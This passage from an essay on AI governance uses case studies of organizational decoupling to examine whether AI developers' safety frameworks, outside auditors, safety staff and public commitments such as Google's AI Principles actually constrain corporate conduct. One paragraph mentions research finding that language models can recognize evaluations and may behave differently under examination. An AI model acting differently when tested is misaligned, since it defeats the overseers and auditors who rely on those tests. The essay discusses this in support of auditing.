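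Auditors first need access. An auditor who sees only a finished model and a summary of the developer's tests knows about as much as a toy-factory auditor on an announced visit. To find out whether a company kept its promise, the auditor would need the raw test results, the model versions that staff use internally, and records of who approved the release and what objections they heard. Private conversations with employees would help for the same reason that interviews outside the factory gates did. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such deep access creates security risks, since someone could steal secrets from the auditor.

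*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues in 2026, argues that publishing more information cannot replace such access, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many relevant details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking designed to withstand deliberate deception. The example of the Chinese factories is a good reason to state which level an audit has reached, since a certificate from an easily fooled auditor may be worse than none.

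The timing of inspections also matters. The toy suppliers broke the limits on hours in the busy season, when orders were due. An AI developer is under most pressure in the weeks before a release, so an auditor who comes on a fixed date each year could miss the only decisions in which the framework conflicts with the developer's business interests.

The auditor also has to be competent. The result of a dangerous-capability test depends on how hard the tester tries to draw the capability out, and a half-hearted test gives a reassuring result, just as leaving a chimney unsampled does. Models can also sometimes recognize a test, as Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. An auditor therefore has to consider whether the model, as well as its developer, behaves differently under examination. The Dutch inspectors' question is useful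 here too: how does the developer know that its tests would have caught the problem?

Independence may be the hardest of these to arrange. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* in 2025. OpenAI had given it unusually sensitive information, including access to the model's reasoning. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, so it avoids the most obvious conflict in Gujarat. But when an evaluator relies on a company's goodwill for access, the risk of losing that access could still discourage harsh findings.

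One remedy, modeled on the Gujarat reforms, is for developers to pay into a common fund, a third party to assign the auditors, and a second team to repeat a random share of the tests without warning. Random assignment would be harder to run than it was with Gujarat's hundreds of plants, because there are only a handful of leading developers and few organizations able to test their models. Safety judgments are also harder to repeat than measurements of particles in a chimney, though a second team can rerun a capability test. The penalty for misleading an auditor should probably be larger than the penalty for honestly reporting a missed target, as it came to be in the toy trade.

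Even a truthful audit has to reach someone who can act on it. Gujarat's plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Some recent AI laws let officials demand information and impose fines, but an auditor invited by a developer usually has only the powers in its contract. A developer that dislikes the findings can choose not to invite that auditor again.

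## New staff who take the rules seriously

A company can stop inviting an outside auditor, but the employees it hires to run a policy are there every day. They see records that an auditor would have to ask for, and some stay long enough to gain a say in decisions. In the earlier calculation, employees who believe in a rule raise *a*, what a company loses by breaking a rule its own people accept. They may also raise *r*, what it loses by rewriting the rule, since people who object to breaking a rule will often object to weakening it. AI developers write their own rules, and inspection does little to raise *r*, so new staff could matter more than inspectors there.

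Managers who adopt a policy for show have no obvious reason to hire people who will enforce it. At the Bureau of Reclamation, the courts left managers little choice but to do so. At a government agency in a post-communist country, managers hired reformers without any court involvement because they needed reformers to keep up appearances.

### A funding formula becomes real

*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes how the agency adopted a formula for distributing its funds in 1995. The old guard of senior officials wanted the legitimacy of a formula without giving up their say over the money, so they kept handing out nearly 40 percent of the funds ad hoc.

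Even a formula adopted for show needs people to collect the data, do the calculations and produce figures that look right to an informed outsider. The agency therefore hired young economists and statisticians who had those skills. They also thought that a formula was the right way to divide public money, and they wanted the agency to use the one it had.

At first the recruits could do little about it, because older officials still made the decisions. Over the following years those officials retired and the recruits moved up into their positions. The recruits also found allies who supported the formula. From 2005 the agency applied the formula fully, and by 2008 it gave out less than 3 percent of the funds ad hoc.

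The old guard had principled reasons for its resistance. These officials thought experienced people who knew the particular circumstances could divide the money better than a formula could. They may have been right in some cases, because a formula can leave out whatever is hard to measure. The Yavapai made the same complaint about the study of Orme Dam. The share of money that went through the formula is a good measure of recoupling, but it doesn't show whether the money did more good after 2005 than before.

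Several things had to go right for the recruits, the first being that keeping up the show required real skill. An organization can display a No Smoking sign for decades without employing anyone who cares about smoke, but using a statistical formula tends to mean hiring statisticians. If the old guard had been able to run the formula themselves, or had paid a consultant to run it once a year, they might never have hired anyone who wanted to use it.

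The recruits' belief mattered as much as their skill. An economist who regarded the formula as a harmless fiction could have produced the same figures for years and done nothing more. The agency's managers faced a dilemma, because the training that made people good at the work also tended to make them think it was worth doing.

Promotion then gave the recruits power that their original jobs had not included. An agency that filled its senior posts from outside, or kept its technicians in a separate unit with no chance of promotion, could have gone on employing people who believed in the formula without changing how it spent its money. The formula was not fully applied until ten years after it was adopted, and throughout that time the recruits had to stay and the formula had to remain official policy.

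This study covers one agency, where recoupling happened. There may be many others where young economists got bored and left or came to share the old guard's view, and we can't tell how many from one success. The country was also changing fast between 1995 and 2005, so officials who preferred discretion might have lost influence whoever the agency had hired. Even then, someone inside the agency would have had to be willing and able to apply the formula.

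### What happens when enforcement comes suddenly

The economists gained control gradually, as the people who disagreed with them left. Hallett (2010), in *The Myth Incarnate*, studied a faster change at an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had accepted accountability in principle but left teachers largely free to run their classrooms as they liked. Then a new principal arrived who meant to enforce it. She watched classrooms closely and expected teaching to match the official standards.

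Teachers no longer knew what a good day's work looked like. Hallett calls this epistemic distress, the loss of a settled understanding of one's own job. The teachers described the situation as turmoil, looked back on the earlier arrangement as better, and organized against the principal. Practice had moved closer to policy, but the fight consumed much of the school's energy.

*Inhabited institutionalism* (Carrigan, 2020) summarizes the approach that Hallett's work belongs to. In this approach, outside pressures shape but do not completely determine how people deal with each other at work, so the same demand for accountability can turn out quite differently in two schools. Speed may therefore not explain all the trouble. The principal's manner may have mattered, and classroom teaching is harder to bring under a rule than a budget is. Still, it seems important that the agency's new practice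 came in with new people, while the school asked people who had built their working lives around the old practice to give it up.

Some principals avoid the fight by enforcing the rule only while a teacher is being evaluated. Duncan and Everitt (2022) studied how principals carried out state-required teacher evaluations. The evaluations caused teachers stress, and principals often allowed or even helped them to put on a "dog and pony show", a lesson that followed district policy while the evaluator was in the room but differed from their ordinary teaching. Duncan and Everitt call this "instantiated recoupling" and count it as a new form of ceremonial conformity. The toy factories had put on similar performances for their auditors, but the factory managers were deceiving the inspector, while in these schools the inspector was complicit.

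So giving someone formal authority to enforce a rule may be a weaker guarantee than it looks. The principals had all the power they needed, but they had to keep working with the same teachers after the evaluation, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

### Specialists who outlasted the enforcers

American equal-opportunity law is a broader test of whether staff can keep a rule in effect, because the government first increased enforcement and then cut it. In 1964 Congress banned job discrimination by most employers but didn't define discrimination, and for some years few employers worried about the law. The courts and Congress strengthened it in the early 1970s. *The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) reports that lawsuits rose from several hundred a year to more than 5,000 by the end of the decade.

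Employers still did not know exactly what would satisfy a judge, so they hired specialists to work it out. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. Employers kept the programs anyway, which suggests that avoiding penalties was not their only purpose. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, argue that the programs survived because the specialists had become a constituency for them inside the organization. The specialists had promoted the programs as protection against lawsuits, but now they presented much the same practices as good for efficiency and called them diversity management.

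Dobbin and Sutton found a similar pattern across 279 employers and several areas of law. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the share with a health and safety office doubled to over 30 percent, and 40 percent created equal-opportunity offices. Employers kept creating these offices after the enforcement cuts. In 1975, writers in management journals told executives to set them up for legal reasons, but by 1985 they were saying that the offices helped to manage people well.

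The vagueness of American law seems to have helped. Dobbin and Sutton contrast it with French law, which required employers to reserve 3 percent of jobs for people with disabilities. An employer can follow that rule without a department of experts. American law banned discrimination but left employers to work out what that meant, so they needed full-time specialists. Those specialists had an interest in making their job look necessary, and Dobbin and Sutton say they exaggerated the danger of lawsuits to get money and staff.

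This doesn't show that the surviving offices achieved anything, since an office can be as ceremonial as a policy. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, come closer to measuring results. They combined federal workforce reports from 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey of when each had adopted various diversity programs, and looked at who became a manager after adoption.

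Programs that made somebody responsible had the broadest effects. After an employer appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds that a manager was a white woman, a black woman or a black man rose by 11, 13 and 14 percent. After it created a diversity committee, those odds rose by 19, 27 and 12 percent. Diversity training alone did little, and the odds for black women fell by 7 percent after it. But training, mentoring and similar programs worked better at workplaces that had also assigned someone to monitor progress.

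The percentages may make the changes look larger than they are. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4 percent of managers to an estimated 1.8 percent. The federal reports also put everyone above first-line supervisor in one category, so the gains may have been mostly at the bottom of management.

Employers chose whether to appoint someone, and those that did may also have been getting more serious about the problem in other ways. Kalev and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between workplaces, and got similar results when they compared only employers that adopted a given program at some point. They also tested whether some event in the two or three years before adoption could explain the changes. It would still be hard to rule out that a new chief executive who cared about the issue appointed a committee and changed hiring in the same month.

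### Compliance staff who change the rule

The equal-opportunity specialists kept their programs by persuading managers that the programs were good for business. Edelman, a sociologist of law, and colleagues studied how this affected the law, and their findings are much less encouraging.

For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the people who handled discrimination complaints inside large organizations. These staff took up complaints and tried to restore good working relations. But they understood civil rights law as a general standard of fair treatment, consistent with good management, and they tended to recast discrimination complaints as personality clashes or poor supervision. An employee might get a transfer or an apology without anyone addressing the legal question.

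Edelman, Fuller and Mara-Drita (2001) found a related shift in what managers wrote about diversity, and called it the managerialization of law. The managers widened the idea to include differences that civil rights law does not cover. Kalev and colleagues, citing this work among others, mention trainers who drew attention away from the groups the law protects by including parents and smokers. Plitmann, in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard*, reviews both lines of research and treats the apparent failure of diversity in organizations as one of their central findings.

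Edelman and other colleagues later reported in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) that federal judges had increasingly deferred to employers' internal structures, such as grievance procedures, without closely examining whether they worked. If that is right, compliance staff can affect more than their own employer's conduct, because their version of the rule can become the one that courts apply.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because specialists can slightly raise the number of women in management and also turn a legal right into a management technique. They depend on executives for their budgets, and executives listen to arguments about productivity. Specialists can keep a softer version of the program going by finding a reading of the law that managers accept, whereas insisting on the strictest reading may lose them the budget, even if it is correct.

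The agency's economists did not soften their rule in the same way, probably in part because their formula produced a number, and the money either matched it or didn't. They had also learned at university, not from their managers, what it meant to apply a formula correctly. "Do not discriminate" is much vaguer. That vagueness creates jobs for specialists, but it also lets them, or their managers, decide what the rule means. A precise rule gives staff who believe in it a definite requirement to insist on, though it may give an organization less reason to hire them.

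### Staff who neither reform nor pretend

Staff who believe in a policy can also fail to get it put into practice. *Microfoundations of decoupling* (Vo, Culié and Mounoud, 2016) followed a multinational company with 40,000 employees that had officially adopted knowledge management in 2002. The company had just made a large acquisition and wanted to assure financial analysts that it could handle the transition, and a prestigious consulting firm recommended the idea. Top managers announced it as a strategic priority but implemented it cheaply. They appointed a chief knowledge officer and a few knowledge managers, who ran two websites for employees to share what they knew, but hardly anyone used them.

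One of the researchers spent a day at the company every two weeks from 2004 to 2008, and then interviewed seven of the knowledge managers at length. Earlier research had mostly described such people either as props, who fill a post so that the company can point to it, or as reformers, who put the policy into practice. Vo and colleagues thought these seven fitted neither description. All seven suffered from stress, and the researchers sorted their experiences into four types: trapped missionaries, recognized opportunists, disoriented escapees and safe servants.

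They were also the most committed of the company's knowledge managers. The researchers left out some knowledge managers whose bosses had asked them not to spend too much time on the role. In 2006 the company abolished the post of chief knowledge officer and stopped mentioning knowledge management in its internal communications, but it kept the websites and the knowledge managers. After six years the policy was no closer to shaping how the other employees worked.

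The agency's economists controlled a formula that allocated money, so others had to live with their decisions. The knowledge managers had no such power and could only ask 40,000 people to visit a website. When the post above them was abolished, they also lost their most obvious route to promotion. Conviction on its own seems to have made their work more painful but no more effective.

An employee might also carry out a ceremonial rule because they misunderstand it. Managers who adopt a policy for show can hardly say so in the manual, so a newcomer who reads it can't tell that the policy is optional and, if nobody explains, may just follow it. This could start a real practice without any reformer, particularly after a wave of hiring, when few staff remember what the policy was for. But one conversation with a more experienced colleague can end the practice, unless other people have come to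 rely on it by then.

### Safety staff at AI developers

An AI developer that publishes a safety framework needs specialists for much the same reason that the agency did. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it needs people who know how to draw out a model's capabilities and people who know the biology. Outside researchers read the published results, and some would notice amateurish work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its framework, at $555,000 a year plus equity (TechCrunch, *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*, 2025). That is a high salary for a post that exists only for show, but we can't tell from it how often executives will take the person's advice.

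Many of the senior people have come from research in machine learning or the sciences, and fewer from auditing, law or safety engineering. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's first head of preparedness, was a professor of computer science at MIT. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic put in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, was a theoretical physicist before he co-founded the company. Their backgrounds fit the nature of the work, though two examples don't establish a pattern. Researchers share strong standards for what counts as a good experiment, but they have no license to lose for signing off on a bad one and no professional body to back them when they refuse to sign.

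They do seem to believe in the work. In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its Grok 4 model without publishing a safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. xAI published a report on the model the following month. The critics worked for competitors, and xAI may have been planning a report anyway. But no law required one at the time, and the researchers' criticism is a sign of what Hart called the internal point of view. The specialists in equal-opportunity law also had a professional community like this, which helped them keep their programs when enforcement declined.

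Their authority is less certain. From 1971 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement, the US government told its contractors to put someone in charge of affirmative action who had "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" that the job required. Few AI companies have promised as much to their safety staff. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Anthropic went considerably further by giving its responsible scaling officer a part in approving the training and release of models. But Kaplan, who held that post, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he had a large stake in the business that the policy was meant to restrain. It may not be possible for one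 person to have both authority and independence, because an employee with enough standing to stop a release will usually benefit from releases.

OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after it did poorly on alignment tests, which suggests that the people who run the tests can affect a release even where they only advise. It would take several such cases, with some idea of what each cost the company, to tell whether executives defer to safety staff when it is expensive or only when the model also has other problems.

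The agency's recruits won by outlasting their opponents, but AI safety staff often leave. OpenAI formed its preparedness team in October 2023 and moved Madry to other work the following July. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by the summer of 2025 and was running recruitment. OpenAI filled the post again in February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic. That same month, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team after about sixteen months. OpenAI described this as the ordinary reorganization of a fast-moving company. That may be true, but frequent reorganization makes it harder for safety staff to stay long enough to outlast their opponents.

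Staff have left Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, Sharma described repeatedly seeing how hard it is, at the company and elsewhere, to let values govern actions. Anthropic still seems to retain staff better than its rivals. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Those figures cover all kinds of employees, and retention may be different among safety staff.

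Even at the best of these rates, with a company keeping 80 percent of its staff over every two years, only about a third of a group of recruits would remain after the decade this process takes. That might be enough, since the agency did not need every economist to stay. The bigger problem is who leaves. At the agency, the skeptics retired and believers took their jobs. The leading AI companies are mostly run by founders who are decades from retirement, and the people who leave are often those who wanted stricter rules. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave with him, so a reformer there could not have counted on many allies among colleagues.

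Staff can still have influence by leaving or threatening to leave. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how its models should respond to users in distress, also left for Anthropic in January 2026. When people can change employers this easily, a company that ignores its safety team risks losing it to a competitor, and some executives will care about that. The threat protects a rule best if staff make it before a decision. Once they have left, the company can no longer keep them by following the rule, and the remaining staff may be less willing to object.

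Speed could also help the reformers. An AI company may double in size within a year or two, and a researcher who joined at the start of that period can be running a department by the end. The agency's economists waited a decade for the chance to apply their formula, and a recruit at an AI company might not need that long to gain influence. But the formula was still in place when the economists got their chance, while an AI company can rewrite its framework as quickly as it promotes its staff. It can also hire hundreds of people who have never heard the arguments for the old version.

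Edelman's findings suggest a less visible way for this route to fail. Safety teams can keep their budgets by working on problems that executives already want solved, such as models that embarrass the company or annoy paying customers. This work is useful, and some of it prevents real harm, but it seldom requires a company to delay a profitable model. A safety department could grow every year, staffed by people who sincerely believe in their work, while the promise to hold back a dangerous model goes untested. The rules most like the formula, which state in advance what the company must do after a given test result, would resist this best.

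## Holding an organization to its written words

When a rule spells out what a company must do after a given test result, anyone can quote it, compare it with what the company did, and ask about the difference. If being caught out is damaging enough, the company may begin to follow a rule it never took seriously. Political scientists call this entrapment. A critic doesn't need the right to see the company's records, as an inspector does, or have to wait years for a promotion, as the economists with the funding formula did.

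The argument that entrapment can bind an organization has five premises:

1. The text is public, and specific enough for people to tell when the organization has departed from it.
2. Someone with standing cites it, meaning someone the audience will not write off as a crank or an enemy.
3. An audience the organization depends on is listening. It might consist of customers, recruits, lenders or other governments.
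4. Open inconsistency would cost the organization more than compliance.
5. The organization cannot cheaply rewrite the text.

If all five conditions hold, a sensible organization will comply with its policy, whatever it intended when it published the text. In the earlier calculation, people who quote a policy raise *p*, the chance that a breach comes to light, and *c*, the damage when it does. Whether they also raise *r*, what the organization loses by rewriting the policy, depends on whether the audience treats a withdrawn promise as a broken one. The best-known successes are poor evidence of this, because most involve texts that no single party could amend.

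### Hypocrisy, shame and aspiration

People who make this argument tend to draw on three theories, which make different claims.

The phrase "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" comes from *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000), which compares the people who wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and Paris in 1789. It refers to how speakers who care only about their own interests still have to present their proposals in public as good for everyone. In Paris, where crowds followed the debates, the delegates argued entirely in terms of the public interest. The Philadelphia delegates met in secret, partly so they could change their minds. Madison later said that if they had committed themselves publicly, they would have supposed that "consistency required them to maintain their ground".

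Elster's claim is about what people say in a debate. It helps explain how people come to write down high-minded promises they don't much care about, but it doesn't imply that anyone will keep them. Madison's remark comes closer to entrapment. It is also a warning, since people can feel bound to a bad position as easily as to a good one.

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig developed a theory of how earlier words change later decisions through "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on a community's own norms. He wanted to explain why the European Union agreed to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe when several members expected to lose money or influence. Western governments had praised European unity throughout the Cold War, when they had to give up nothing for it. After 1989 the new democracies and their supporters quoted that praise back to them. Jacques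 Delors, president of the European Commission, complained about politicians who made speeches "with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday. In Schimmelfennig's account, opponents of enlargement did not change their minds, but they stopped objecting openly. The first membership talks began in March 1998.

The order of events fits the theory, though Schimmelfennig had no direct evidence that shame moved the reluctant governments. Other scholars think self-interest can explain enlargement well enough. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, returned to the theory after twenty years and mostly defended it. But one of them, Thomas Risse, argued that a government that doesn't care about its reputation in the community cannot be entrapped. The EU repeatedly reminded Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary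 of its commitments to the rule of law, to no effect. Appeals to principle also failed to move Hungary and Türkiye when they held up Sweden's entry into NATO, and the other members eventually had to strike deals.

Schimmelfennig replied that conditions for entrapment had weakened after 2005. The newer applicants fell further short of the EU's democratic standards, so their supporters had a weaker case. Enlargement had also become unpopular with voters, and a government that fears its voters is harder to shame in Brussels. A company is probably also harder to shame when its investors and biggest customers would welcome its breaking a commitment.

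In the third theory, an organization's words can change what it does even without a critic. *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, by Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), considers managers who announce ideals of corporate social responsibility (CSR) that their company does not yet meet. It argues that the gap between words and action isn't necessarily bad, because announcing an ideal can stimulate people to work toward it. Their later paper, *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), puts more emphasis on how uncertain this is, since the outcome depends on how other people take up the announcement, which the speaker cannot plan. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) adds that such talk makes employees look more closely at what the company does, and that they may disengage if managers keep talking while nothing improves. These papers are conceptual, so they give reasons to think that talk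 can lead to action but not much idea of how often it does.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The classic case of people holding a government to its words began in August 1975, when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, and in return they agreed to passages on human rights and on contact between people in East and West. The Act was a political declaration that no court could enforce. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, is said to have reassured colleagues that "we are masters in our own house". The signatories had promised to publish the text, and the main Soviet newspapers printed it in full.

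In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents in Moscow founded a group to monitor compliance with the Helsinki Final Act. They collected reports of political prisoners, persecuted believers and families refused permission to emigrate. They matched the reports to the relevant passages of the Act and sent them to the governments that had signed it. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77, a manifesto of January 1977, cited the Final Act and two United Nations covenants that the government had just printed in its register of laws.

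Soviet dissidents had tried this before. In December 1965 protesters in Moscow called on the authorities to respect the Soviet constitution, which also promised rights that the state ignored. After Helsinki they also had a foreign audience. The signatories had agreed to hold follow-up conferences, and Western diplomats could raise abuses at Belgrade in 1977 and Madrid from 1980 as breaches of a text the Soviet Union had signed. The US Congress set up a commission to track such abuses.

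For years the results were dismal. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court gave him seven years in a labor camp and five in exile. By September 1982 so many members of the Moscow group were in prison, in exile or abroad that the remaining few disbanded it. At that point it would have been reasonable to call the Final Act ceremonial. But under Mikhail Gorbachev the government released Orlov in 1986 and accepted far more detailed human rights commitments at a conference in Vienna that ended in January 1989.

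In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), Daniel Thomas argues that the Final Act helped end communist rule because dissidents and their Western allies made human rights a condition of good relations. There are many rival explanations, including the stagnant Soviet economy, the collapse in oil revenue, and Gorbachev's own convictions and his decision not to use force to save the governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. Some of these are compatible with Thomas's explanation, since a leader who needed Western trade and arms agreements had more reason to care what Western governments thought of his prisons. The Final Act clearly changed what dissidents could demand and what diplomats could raise, but it is far less certain how much of the later change in Soviet conduct it caused.

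The Soviet government also could not change the text without the agreement of the other 34 signatories. It could have repudiated the whole document, but that would have put at risk the passages on borders, which were the reason it had signed. A promise is harder to drop when dropping it also endangers something the promiser wants to keep.

### Treaties that governments ratified and ignored

One famous case isn't enough to tell how often this works. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) examined data on government repression around the world from 1976 to 1999. It found that governments that ratified the main human rights treaties did not go on to treat their citizens better, and in some of the analyses they treated them worse. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggested that ratification gives a government legitimacy while requiring almost nothing in return, and may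 even provide cover for further abuse.

They also found that governments behaved better where more citizens belonged to international nongovernmental organizations. They argued that these links give local activists allies abroad who can publicize a government's failure to comply with a treaty it signed. If they are right, the treaty does little until someone can cite it to an audience that matters to the government, as the second and third premises of the entrapment argument would suggest.

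The finding has other possible explanations. A repressive government can stop its citizens from joining international organizations, and a country becoming freer for unrelated reasons will acquire more of these links. Statistical controls for democracy and wealth only partly address this. The measure of repression is also questionable, because it is coded from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the reports' writers have become stricter over time, so a country that improves can get the same score year after year. Once he adjusted for this, human rights appeared to have improved, and countries that had ratified the convention against torture did better, not worse. Cingranelli and Filippov objected in 2018 that the apparent improvement depended heavily on how the model treated data on mass killings. Risse, in the debate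 published by Leuffen and colleagues, accepts that standards have risen and that conditions have improved. The claim that ratification makes things worse now looks doubtful, but there is still little sign that signing a treaty achieves much on its own.

Beth Simmons's finding in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) may explain why the average effect is so small. She found that treaties mattered most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens of a stable democracy already have most of the rights in the treaty, while in a stable dictatorship it is too dangerous to demand them. People in the other countries have a reason to cite the treaty and some chance of surviving if they do. Companies presumably vary in the same way, since a policy is of little use to staff who expect to lose their jobs for quoting it.

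### Bankers, campaigners and coached workers

Banks that finance dams, mines and power plants had an experience closer to what AI companies might go through. In the early 2000s campaigners attacked four of them, including Citigroup, over projects that damaged forests and local communities. In June 2003 the four banks and six others launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for judging the social and environmental risks of large projects. Joining was easy, and one campaigner said that a bank needed only to issue a press release. By September 2011 the standard had 70 adopters.

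*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) tracks what people said about the principles over eight years, using 42 interviews and more than 750 documents. At first the banks talked mostly about how many had signed up and why signing made business sense. Campaigners answered that the principles were a fig leaf. In confidential interviews, people in the industry described ways around the rules, such as putting a project in a lower risk category or relabeling the loan as general corporate finance, which the principles did not cover.

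From about 2007 the banks began to talk more like their critics. They wrote about training, internal procedures and public reporting, and promised to do better, which amounted to admitting they had not done enough. A compliance manager at one bank recalled that bankers first told campaigners greater transparency was impossible, then decided some years later that they could manage it. A campaigner said the banks would resist a demand for some years and then offer a diluted version of it, such as a working group. Some compliance staff welcomed the outside pressure because it helped them in arguments with colleagues who cared only about profit.

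Haack and colleagues call this moral entrapment and think it leads to a "creeping commitment". But they acknowledge that they could not show that the criticism caused the banks to change their language, or that any particular bank changed its lending. A bank can learn to talk about implementation without implementing anything. When the banks drafted a third version of the principles, BankTrack, the campaigners' network, was still accusing them of ignoring climate risk, and complained that the draft had taken fifteen months of talks.

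Perhaps the best evidence that the principles had some force came from banks that had refused to join. Several of their representatives told the researchers they were afraid the principles "may get out of control". They seem to have expected to be held to whatever they signed, much like the police agencies that preferred to leave their practices unwritten.

Twenty years of increasingly earnest language did not make leaving the principles damaging enough to deter four large American banks. In March 2024 Citigroup (a founder), JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all withdrew, saying they would continue to manage these risks under their own policies. By then Republican politicians were attacking banks for having environmental policies at all, so an American bank could win approval by leaving.

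Employees can also learn of a promise from their employer's attempts to fake compliance. For *Opening the 'Black Box'*, a study of labor certification in China, Tim Bartley and Lu Zhang visited a toy factory in Guangdong that supplied Wal-Mart and Disney. Its managers coached workers to give auditors the right answers. "It becomes real if a company fakes [it for] a long time," said the owner, whom Egels-Zandén quotes. The owner said the coaching taught the workers what they were entitled to, and they began to ask for it.

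The story's logic is sound, since a manager can't teach workers to recite their rights without telling them what those rights are, but it is one owner's account. Egels-Zandén found little or no sign of the same effect at the four toy factories he studied, three of which had coached their workers in 2004. Workers who ask for better conditions also have the most success when they are hard to replace, as they were in Guangdong by 2009.

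### Google's AI Principles

The fullest test of entrapment at an AI company began in 2017, when Google started work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Few employees knew about it until early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a signed letter that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. On June 1, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and six days later Pichai published a set of AI Principles.

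The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas. The list was specific by the standards of corporate ethics, but it left gaps. For example, it did not rule out a cloud computing contract with a defense ministry, even if the ministry used the computers to plan air strikes, because injury is not the principal purpose of such a contract.

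Google's AI principles seem to have had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. But it also admitted that it lacked some required security certifications, and most observers expected Amazon to win, so Google may have given up very little.

Employees soon invoked the principles in other protests. In August 2018 about 1,400 signed a letter about Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. They said the principles were not enough, since the work had gone ahead with them in place. Google later abandoned the project, but by then it also faced criticism from Congress, human rights groups and its own privacy staff. In May 2024 around 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking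 Google to end its contracts with military organizations, arguing that this work went against its AI Principles. *Time* reported that August that the signatories had received no meaningful response. Google said that its contract with the Israeli government, which troubled many of them, was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

By 2024 Google had a public text, employees with obvious standing to cite it, and press coverage, but management could still answer by reading the text narrowly. Objecting had also become riskier. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-in protests over the Israeli contract.

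On February 4, 2025, Google published a new version of the principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. The new text promises human oversight and due diligence to keep the company's work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This promise is much harder to quote against a particular contract than a promise not to build weapons.

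The change brought Google some bad press and angered some employees. The Alphabet Workers Union objected that the company had not asked its staff, and Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch condemned the decision. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join a union, partly because Google had dropped the pledge. The company's shares fell the day after the announcement, but it had released its quarterly results on the same day as the announcement, and analysts blamed slow cloud sales and heavy spending. There is no sign that investors or customers cared about the principles.

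Google's military work then expanded. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on a new AI platform for its staff. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and hundreds of Google employees signed an open letter urging Google to hold to the same limits. That April *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful purpose, just after hundreds of employees had asked Pichai to refuse.

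In 2024, the employees could accuse management of breaking a rule, but two years later they could do little more than ask for a new one. This weakened their position, because the company can decline a request without contradicting itself.

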